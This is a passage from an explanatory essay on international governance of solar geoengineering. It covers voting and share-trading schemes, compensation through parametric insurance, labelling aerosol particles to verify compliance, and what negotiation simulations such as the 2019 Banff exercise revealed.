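In an open coalition, a few states would begin and promise to admit any country that accepted the rules. The promise matters because coalitions gain by keeping reluctant countries out, as the earlier example showed. Under the promise, a country that wanted less cooling could join and vote for less. In 2011, the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, a project convened by the Royal Society and two partners, discussed a similar idea for research. Under that idea, governments would have to pay or meet certain conditions to take part, and membership would grow over time. An entry fee would keep out countries that weren't serious, but it could also exclude the poorest, whose people may have the most to gain or lose.

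An expert body could work like a central bank, with governments setting the goal and specialists adjusting the dose. It would respond faster than an assembly if a volcano erupted or the models turned out to be wrong. But governments would still have to choose λ. The Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative also left open whether members of such a body should use their own judgement or follow their governments' instructions, which would in effect make them diplomats.

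Being able to stop a programme quickly is dangerous once the programme masks more than about 0.4 °C of warming. Weitzman's model includes the amount of cooling but not how fast it changes, so it omits the harm from sudden warming if a quarter of the votes ordered an abrupt end to a large programme. A sensible treaty would let a minority order a reduction but spread it over many years. It would also need several operators or a reserve fleet, so that no country could cause a termination shock by grounding its own aircraft.

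### Dividing up the right to cool

Lockley (2019), in *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering*, offers an alternative to voting. Countries would agree on the most cooling that anyone could justify, such as a return to the pre-industrial temperature, and divide it among themselves. Each could use its share, leave it unused or trade it, so the temperature would depend on every country's choices. Lockley compares this to a hot railway carriage in which passengers open only the windows behind their own seats.

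Suppose the five countries set a maximum of 1.0 °C of cooling and each get a share of 0.2 °C. D and E would use their full shares, bringing the total to 0.4 °C. C would be satisfied with that, and A and B would not want any more, so cooling would stop there, at the same level as under a simple majority.

Trading shares could reduce cooling further. A and B would each gain 0.15 if cooling fell to 0.2 °C, while C, D and E would each lose 0.05. A and B could therefore pay the other three to leave enough of their shares unused and still gain overall. In principle, trade would reach the amount of cooling with the lowest total loss without anyone having to choose a voting threshold. In practice, countries that feared cooling would have to pay others not to impose it on them, and a poor country might be unable to. A rich country could also buy up shares from governments that needed the money. To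 limit this danger, Lockley suggests that no group should be allowed to pool more than 25 per cent of the total.

He expects countries to base the shares on past emissions, although he allows for other measures such as population. If the world had warmed by 2 °C and the United States had caused a quarter of the emissions, it could cool the planet by up to 0.5 °C on its own authority. This would give the most control to the countries that did most to cause the problem and almost none to Niger. Shares based on population would be easier to defend.

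Lockley's system has an advantage in a crisis, because if one country stopped flying, others with unused shares could step in. He also mentions that an agreement could limit how fast any country may reduce its cooling. Like a vote, the system works only if a country that exceeds its share faces consequences. The comparison with a train is weak on that point, because a passenger who reaches across to a stranger's window has to sit beside that person for the rest of the journey, and a country may face no similar pressure.

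### Paying countries that lose

Under the three-quarters rule, A would be worse off than with no cooling and would receive nothing in return. Horton, Lefale and Keith (2020) argue in *Solar Geoengineering, Compensation, and Parametric Insurance* that justice requires compensating countries harmed by the programme, and that a believable promise of compensation could persuade them not to oppose it.

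The traditional way to compensate an injured country is liability, under which an operator pays for damage that the country can trace to its actions. Under a 1972 treaty, a state must pay for damage that its spacecraft cause on the ground, even if it took every care. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. That debris clearly came from one satellite, but nobody could trace a failed monsoon to an aerosol programme with nearly as much confidence. Governments have also resisted liability for climate damage in general, and they left it out of the Paris Agreement.

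A compensation fund avoids some of these difficulties. Operators would pay into it before they began, so a country could still collect if a later government refused to pay or an operator went bankrupt. Administrators could also accept weaker evidence than a court would. International funds already compensate victims of oil spills from tankers without requiring them to prove fault. Someone would still have to decide how much of a drought to blame on the programme, and the answer would vary with the climate model and baseline used.

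Horton and Keith (2019), in *Multilateral Parametric Climate Risk Insurance*, propose that states in favour of deployment underwrite insurance and offer it cheaply to states that fear the consequences. The insurance would be parametric, meaning that it pays a fixed sum when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, for instance when rainfall between June and September falls below a certain total. The insured country wouldn't have to show that the aerosols were responsible, or even that its crops failed.

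Suppose a Sahel country buys insurance that pays $100 million after every dry summer. In Haywood and colleagues' simulation, 11 of the 50 years without injection were dry, so the fair price without a programme is $22 million a year. The operator says its programme won't cause droughts and offers the insurance at that price. The table shows what this promise would cost the operator under the simulated northern programme and under a balanced one, for which it uses the earlier illustrative figure.

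| Programme | Dry years in 50 | Average payout a year | Operator's average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on rainfall | 11 | $22 million | 0 |
| Balanced between hemispheres | 13 | $26 million | $4 million |
| Northern Hemisphere only | 44 | $88 million | $66 million |

An operator that trusted its design would expect a promise to compensate the Sahel for drought to cost little, while one that privately expected drought would not want to make it. Horton and Keith argue that bargaining over the price would turn vague disagreements about climate models into explicit numbers. The promise would also give the operator a continuing reason to choose a design that protected the Sahel. That incentive would weaken if all the world's governments paid through a common pool, because the operator would then pay only a small share.

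Parametric insurance already exists on a modest scale. Governments in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific have set up three regional pools for risks such as drought and cyclones, and the pools have paid out millions of dollars (*Solar geoengineering, governance, and parametric insurance*, Climate Policy, 2019). *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering* (Horton, Lefale and Keith, 2020) examines the Pacific pool as a model.

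A contract that pays out according to a rain gauge and a formula does little for a farmer who has lost a crop if either one is wrong. After a severe drought in 2016, the African pool at first calculated that Malawi did not qualify for a payout, although millions of people there needed food aid. Its formula assumed that farmers planted a slower-growing maize than most of them did. The pool corrected the error and paid about $8 million, but the money arrived many months after the harvest had failed.

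Parametric insurance has other limits. It suits sudden events such as droughts and storms much better than slow harms such as ozone loss or less protein in maize. To set the threshold for payouts, governments would also have to agree on a "normal" amount of rain, which would reopen the dispute over baselines. And since the insurance pays out whatever the cause, an operator would be covering droughts caused by greenhouse gases or chance. Countries that emitted little might think this fair, because most possible operators are large emitters, but it would make the scheme more expensive. No payment would satisfy a government that objected to the programme on principle.

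### Checking that operators keep to the agreement

Voting rules, tradable shares and spending limits are of little use if a member can secretly do more or less than it promised. Lehmann notes that the incentive to break an agreement changes radically if others might not notice. When several countries are releasing aerosols, it is hard to tell how much each has contributed, because winds mix the particles within weeks or months.

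*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a technical solution. Three of the four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, is a consultant to the company. Stardust has a commercial interest in the proposal, since part of it works only with manufactured particles like those the company hopes to sell to governments. Yahav and colleagues say that deployment would be premature and that they are not proposing a system for governing it.

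One proposal is for states to agree on limits to the radiative forcing that the aerosols cause, which could vary with latitude and season. The tonnes released are easy to count but don't determine the cooling exactly. Rainfall matters a great deal to people, but nobody can link it firmly to the programme. The forcing from the aerosols can be measured as an effect of the flights, and it influences the climate directly enough to be worth limiting.

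Satellites would look at the sun through the edge of the atmosphere and measure how much light the haze blocks. From the amount, height and size of the particles, scientists would calculate the forcing, which is the change the haze makes to the Earth's energy balance. Measuring that change directly would be difficult, because it might be only 0.1 to 1 W/m², while the background varies by region between about 100 and 250 W/m² and regional measurements are uncertain by 2 to 3 W/m². Yahav and colleagues estimate that instruments measuring the haze would be accurate to about 5 per cent and cost $150–300 million, compared with $1–3 billion for a system that measures the energy balance. The results would be reliable as monthly averages over areas about 1,000 km across. All the data would go into a public database so that any government could check the calculation.

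Measurements of the whole layer would show that someone had exceeded the limit but not who. To identify the operator, Yahav and colleagues propose labelling the particles during manufacture. Each batch would contain a particular mixture of harmless trace elements or isotopes that matched a public record of where and when an operator released it. The factory's materials and methods would leave a second, secret signature, which could expose a cheat who copied the public label. With 20 trace elements, each at one of ten concentrations, there would be 10²⁰ possible labels. If a programme assigned labels at random to 10 million batches in a year, the chance of any match among them would be about one in two million.

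They describe three ways in which governments might use the system:

- A member secretly releases more than its share. The haze over some latitudes exceeds the limit, and samples contain too many particles with that member's label.
- A country outside the agreement starts its own programme. Samples contain particles with an unknown label or none. This proves that someone else is active, but intelligence or diplomacy may still have to establish who.
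- A member blames another's flights for a drought and demands payment. Officials first check whether the accused country stayed within its forcing limit. If it did, the claim fails, whether or not there was a drought.

The last of these is the most questionable. It would protect operators from false accusations, but it would also block some valid claims. A programme that raised the number of dry years from 11 to 13 in 50 could stay within its forcing limit, and the countries that suffered the extra droughts would get nothing. Compliance with the limit doesn't show that the limit was safe. States could address this by combining the two schemes, using forcing to judge compliance and measured rainfall to decide on insurance payments.

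The labels may also be hard to read in practice. A particle half a micrometre across weighs roughly a tenth of a trillionth of a gram, and any sample from the stratosphere would contain particles from thousands of batches, so a laboratory would have to measure the trace elements in each particle separately. Yahav and colleagues propose testing this in stages, each of which would have to succeed before the next began. The first stage would involve tiny releases. Two or three states would then try to identify each other's particles, and later a larger group would practise detecting a member that had exceeded its limit by a pre-announced amount.

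The particles would also be expensive. Yahav and colleagues estimate about $25 billion a year for 0.7 W/m² of forcing, assuming the particles cost $5 a kilogram. Using Smith and Wagner's conversion, that is about $45 billion a year for each degree of cooling, two and a half times Smith's figure for sulphate. Yahav and colleagues' figures imply that 1.5 °C of cooling would take around 13 million tonnes every year, much more than the 10 million tonnes over several years that Stardust projects.

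A government acting alone would have little reason to pay extra for particles that identified it. Labeled particles would therefore be most useful among countries that had already agreed to cooperate, for instance to check the shares in Lockley's system. They would be less useful against the free driver, whose flights would reveal its identity anyway.

Satellites have tracked sulphate from volcanoes for decades, so the haze can be measured without Stardust's product. Reflective expects new systems for observing the stratosphere to take three to eight years to develop, as part of research on sulphur. Opponents of the technology need to know who is flying as much as supporters do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which draws on the views of more than 250 people, identifies independent monitoring as one of the few measures that would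 be useful whatever a country thinks of the technology.

Who runs the monitoring would matter too. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports that the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders, said in 2023 that for-profit institutions should not lead research on solar geoengineering. The same reasoning applies more strongly to monitoring, because a company that made the particles and supplied the secret signatures would be helping to monitor its own customers.

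In December 2026, Kushnir and his three co-authors argued for measurement again, to a legal and policy audience. The history they cite in its favour is mixed. Agreements such as the Montreal Protocol worked partly because governments could count the chemicals that each country made and used. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But thirty years after countries began signing it, the treaty is still not in force, because several of the states that must ratify it have refused.

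## What happened when people rehearsed the negotiation?

No government has negotiated over a real aerosol programme, so nobody knows whether states would accept a voting rule, a system of shares or an insurance scheme. Researchers have tried to learn how such talks might go by asking people to play the governments. In three simulations reported in 2026, the players couldn't agree on any framework. But in a 2019 exercise, teams confronted with cooling programmes that lacked international authorisation all looked for ways to bring them into ordinary diplomacy. The organisers set up the 2019 exercise very differently from the three simulations, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

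### Three simulations without an agreement

Danielle Young of the University of Leeds, who wrote the rivalry essay with Möller, led three two-day crisis simulations with colleagues from Queen Mary University of London and Imperial College London. *Who decides?* (2026), a summary by ARIA, the British agency that funded the work, gives the results. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and people from civil society groups. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines (points it would not concede), in a setting modelled on today's tensions between states.

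The players did not agree on a framework for governing SAI in any of the three exercises. They bargained mainly over sovereignty and strategic advantage, and less over the climate. Those playing governments also exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to keep outsiders from controlling their domestic experiments.

The line between research and deployment is hard to draw. The first year of Smith and Wagner's tanker flights would cool the planet by about 0.02 °C, far too little to detect. A rule based on effects would class that year as research, while one based on equipment would class it as the start of deployment. A government that wanted to keep its options open would argue for the first rule.

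The players who represented scientists had little influence, especially early on, and false claims made agreement harder. Countries that couldn't produce or check evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms. Something similar happened in the real talks at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, where governments argued over who should gather the facts, though they were contesting scientific authority rather than overlooking it.

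ARIA suggests that cooperation could start with shared research principles, investment in scientific capability and better monitoring. It funds climate research, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Mark Symes, who directs its programme, concedes that "evidence alone will not resolve political disagreement". The simulations support the claim that a country negotiates from a weak position if it can't check what others assert. They don't show that better evidence would have produced an agreement, since the players were mainly arguing about something else.

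The failure of all three simulations is not conclusive, because three independent simulations would all fail one time in eight even if agreement were as likely as not. These three also shared an organiser and a purpose. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference paper on the method, explains that the organisers wanted to find the points at which governance might fail, and did not push players towards an ideal solution as many such games do. The University of Leeds' page on the £462,000 project, *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*, describes a focus on "competitive or non-cooperative mindsets". The same project paid for part of Young's time on the essay with Möller.

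The choice of red lines can also determine the result in advance. If one player is told to refuse foreign inspection of its experiments and another is told to refuse any deal without inspection, they can't agree, however well they negotiate. How the players failed is therefore more informative than how often they failed. The organisers didn't tell them to use the word "research" as cover, and real governments could easily copy the tactic.

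### Four scenarios for 2036

The simulations were part of a larger project led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, which also published four stories set in 2036 for officials to use in planning:

- An international agreement on restraint comes under pressure.
- A company prepares a large outdoor test.
- Misinformation threatens to destabilise an Arctic research programme.
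- One country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether it is true.

The Centre revised the draft stories through more than 100 interviews and, at the same time, through workshops with another 130 people. Lavery and Scharf (2025), in *Strategic foresight on climate-changed futures*, planned to ask each interviewee what they valued in a draft future, what worried them and what would have to change for them to feel safer in it.

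In a separate exercise, 22 experts followed a structured procedure for building scenarios. *Using strategic foresight to bridge the SRM science-diplomacy divide* (Scharf and Lavery, 2025) described the exercise while it was under way. The organisers listed 48 factors that might influence decisions, such as the positions of the great powers and public trust in institutions. The experts were to judge how strongly the factors affected one another, and the organisers would keep the 20 most influential. The experts were then to review several possible outcomes for each of the 20. A scenario combines one outcome for every factor.

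Scharf and Lavery give an example in which five factors, with three or four possible outcomes each, allow 576 combinations. Twenty factors with three outcomes each would allow about 3.5 billion. Four stories can't represent that range or show which future is likely, and ARIA says they are not predictions. The choice of stories also changed. The 2025 plans included a country deploying on its own, possibly in secret, but the closest published story is about an accusation that nobody can verify. That suits a date only ten years away, since Smith expects a full programme to take about two decades.

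The stories are most useful for testing proposed rules. For example, the moratorium on deployment that EU governments want might not cover the company's outdoor test. In the fourth story, satellites could detect new particles in the stratosphere, but the accusation is about preparations on the ground. To settle it, governments would need to inspect factories, aircraft and airfields, or trust someone else's intelligence.

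The Centre also observes from the four stories that politics may drive decisions more than climate science does. Scharf and Lavery, who lead the project, had already written in 2025 that geopolitics and waning cooperation between states would shape the decisions, so this observation repeats what they expected. The Centre also observes that climate officials and security officials discuss the technology separately and don't hear each other. It warns that if people concerned with fairness and future generations stay out of defence circles, others will define the issue there.

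The experts set stricter conditions, finding deployment defensible only alongside faster emission cuts and a credible way to end the programme. But the stories assume that emissions stay close to their current path until 2036. By the experts' standard, deployment in that world would be indefensible unless governments also changed course sharply on emissions.

### What the teams at Banff proposed

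Parson and Reynolds, in *What if someone just does it?*, describe an exercise they ran in 2019 at a summer school in Banff, Canada. About 60 people from 16 countries spent three days in eight teams, two for each of four scenarios. All four scenarios began in 2040, when emissions had been falling for five years but warming had surged past 2.2 °C. In each, solar geoengineering was being used, or was about to be, without international authorisation. The scenarios differed in who was responsible: a group of rich middle powers, a group of climate-vulnerable states (the scenario that Schenuit and co-authors examine), a citizens' movement, or an alliance of fossil-fuel and technology companies. Each team proposed a response, looked for weaknesses in the other team's proposal, and then revised its own or merged the two.

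Dove, Horton and Ricke (2021) reflect in *The middle powers roar* on a scenario they worked on, in which the teams advised the countries deploying the aerosols. In the scenario, Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand, the Netherlands and the five Nordic countries had spent 20 years calling for more research and talks, and had decided to go ahead without the great powers' agreement. Two teams, Bighorn Sheep and Bear, drew up plans for them.

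| | Bighorn Sheep | Bear |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Scientific research | Emergency response to climate catastrophe |
| First step | One to two years of large-scale tests with negligible environmental effects | Ten years of cooling over the Arctic, using 10,000 tonnes of material a day in spring and summer |
| Emission cuts | None promised | 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050 |
| Who could join | Any country that supported the tests politically and financially | Any country that made similar commitments on emissions and carbon removal |
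| Decision on global cooling | Would depend on test results and debate in the UN General Assembly | Already made; new members would get equal votes on how to run it |

Bear's Arctic programme would use nearly 2 million tonnes a year, about as much as a programme described by SRM360 that would cool the globe by 0.1 °C. The team chose the Arctic partly because it is vulnerable and important to the global climate, but perhaps mainly because many of the ten countries have territory there. The programme would also cool the north more than the south. That pattern dried the Sahel in Haywood and colleagues' simulations, though Bear's dose was smaller and much further north.

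The later global programme would add 0.1 W/m² of cooling every year, which would reach about 1 °C in 12 or 13 years at Smith and Wagner's conversion rate. Horton's later work with Smith and Keith implies that middle powers could not sustain this against determined opposition, so the scenario probably gave them more freedom than they would have in reality.

Bear's main criticism of Bighorn Sheep was that a test big enough to detectably change the climate would effectively be deployment. Calling it research could damage the trust needed for wider cooperation. The teams merged their plans, starting from Bear's. Bear's approach also had a weakness, because it used the language of emergency, which Dove and colleagues later warned may undermine a programme's legitimacy.

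Bear expected the strongest opposition from Russia, which might lose new Arctic shipping routes if the sea ice returned. The team discussed secret talks, a weaker programme and compensation, but left Russia out of its formal proposal. In a real negotiation, Russia could have raised the matter itself.

### When citizens do the cooling

The citizens' scenario imagined a "Geohackers' Guild" whose members around the world launched reflective material on weather balloons and small drones, releasing an estimated 500,000 tonnes of sulphur a year by 2040. *Reflections on a hypothetical decentralized grassroots deployment solar geoengineering scenario* (Pasek, Morrow and colleagues, 2021) reports what two teams, Elk and Mountain Goat, recommended as an advisory group to international organisations.

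Both teams wanted better monitoring, including a way for members of the Guild to report launches anonymously. Neither wanted governments to stop the launches immediately, because a partial crackdown might cause sudden swings in temperature or leave one hemisphere with more haze than the other. They also worried that volunteers might lose interest and cause a termination shock. Elk wanted states to develop their own capacity to take over, while Mountain Goat thought planning to buy and launch the same small devices would be enough, at least in the short term.

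The teams disagreed about when to negotiate. Mountain Goat thought the Guild had no right to change the climate for everyone, and wanted immediate talks on a treaty to decide whether the cooling should continue. Elk thought governments should understand the situation better before making law. The organisers had asked both teams to say what the goal of any cooling should be, but neither would. They felt that an unelected committee had no authority to choose one, particularly if its members were, like them, mostly white, male and North American.

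The participants doubted that the scenario could happen. Releasing that much sulphur would take 100 to 200 million successful balloon launches a year, which means about one person in every thousand on Earth launching a balloon every month. Parson and Reynolds were struck by how hard it was to invent a plausible programme led by citizens or companies that would have a substantial, lasting effect on the climate. This is one of the more persuasive results, because the organisers had tried to make such scenarios work. The 2036 story about a company doesn't contradict it, since one outdoor test is much easier than a sustained programme.

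### Why did Banff produce so little conflict?

None of the Banff teams tried to shut the programme down or escalate the dispute, even though many participants were sceptical of solar geoengineering or strongly opposed to it. Once someone had acted, they objected on practical grounds, such as who controlled the programme and how it would affect particular regions. Parson and Reynolds conclude that an unauthorised deployment might start a negotiation in which the deployers gave up some control to gain partners. They acknowledge that they are biased as the organisers and that the result might be an artefact of the exercise.

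One reason to suspect this is that each Banff team worked together on a shared proposal and met opposition mainly as criticism from another team or as an invented event. When Elk imagined Russia walking out of talks and calling any state's deployment an act of war, Mountain Goat dismissed this as political theatre and kept its plan. In Young's simulations, rival governments had their own players, with red lines, who could refuse a plan even if it looked reasonable to the people who wrote it. Banff also assumed moderate progress in climate cooperation, whereas the later simulations were modelled on today's rivalries.

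If Parson and Reynolds are right, their finding is less reassuring than they suggest. Horton's case against acting alone relies on the fear of punishment. A government that expected others to object at first and then negotiate for a share of control would have less to fear, and might start a small programme to force those negotiations. The middle powers in the scenario had that aim. Parson and Reynolds expect the first steps of a deployment to be meant more to send other powers a message than to achieve a particular climate.

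The two exercises are most clearly alike in how participants used research. Bighorn Sheep presented its programme as science and planned to rely on existing legal protections for scientific inquiry. Years later, players in Young's simulations used the same ambiguity about what counts as research to protect their own experiments. One group was planning a deployment and the other was bargaining over rules, so the tactic seems unlikely to be a product of either script. A treaty that covered deployment but left research undefined would encourage this tactic.

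Time limits weaken the evidence from both exercises. Parson and Reynolds expect a real dispute to unfold in stages over several years, so two or three days can cover little more than its opening. Pasek and colleagues say that the short schedule caused misunderstandings and that teams favoured drama over realism. In one invented event, a faction of the Guild cooled the tropics far below their pre-industrial temperature, and nobody calculated whether the faction could do this. Pasek and colleagues recommend a slower exercise in which teams must justify such claims with numbers or other evidence.

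The choice of players also matters. Academics and campaigners don't answer to voters or take instructions from a government, and they may know far more about the subject than most ministers. The laboratory experiment in Bologna had the opposite weakness, because its students knew nothing of the climate setting. But its organisers could change one rule and measure the difference, which nobody has reported doing with a negotiation. Organisers could give several groups identical roles and red lines, but give only half the groups an agreed definition of research. If the groups with the definition reached agreement more often, negotiators would have a good reason to settle it first.
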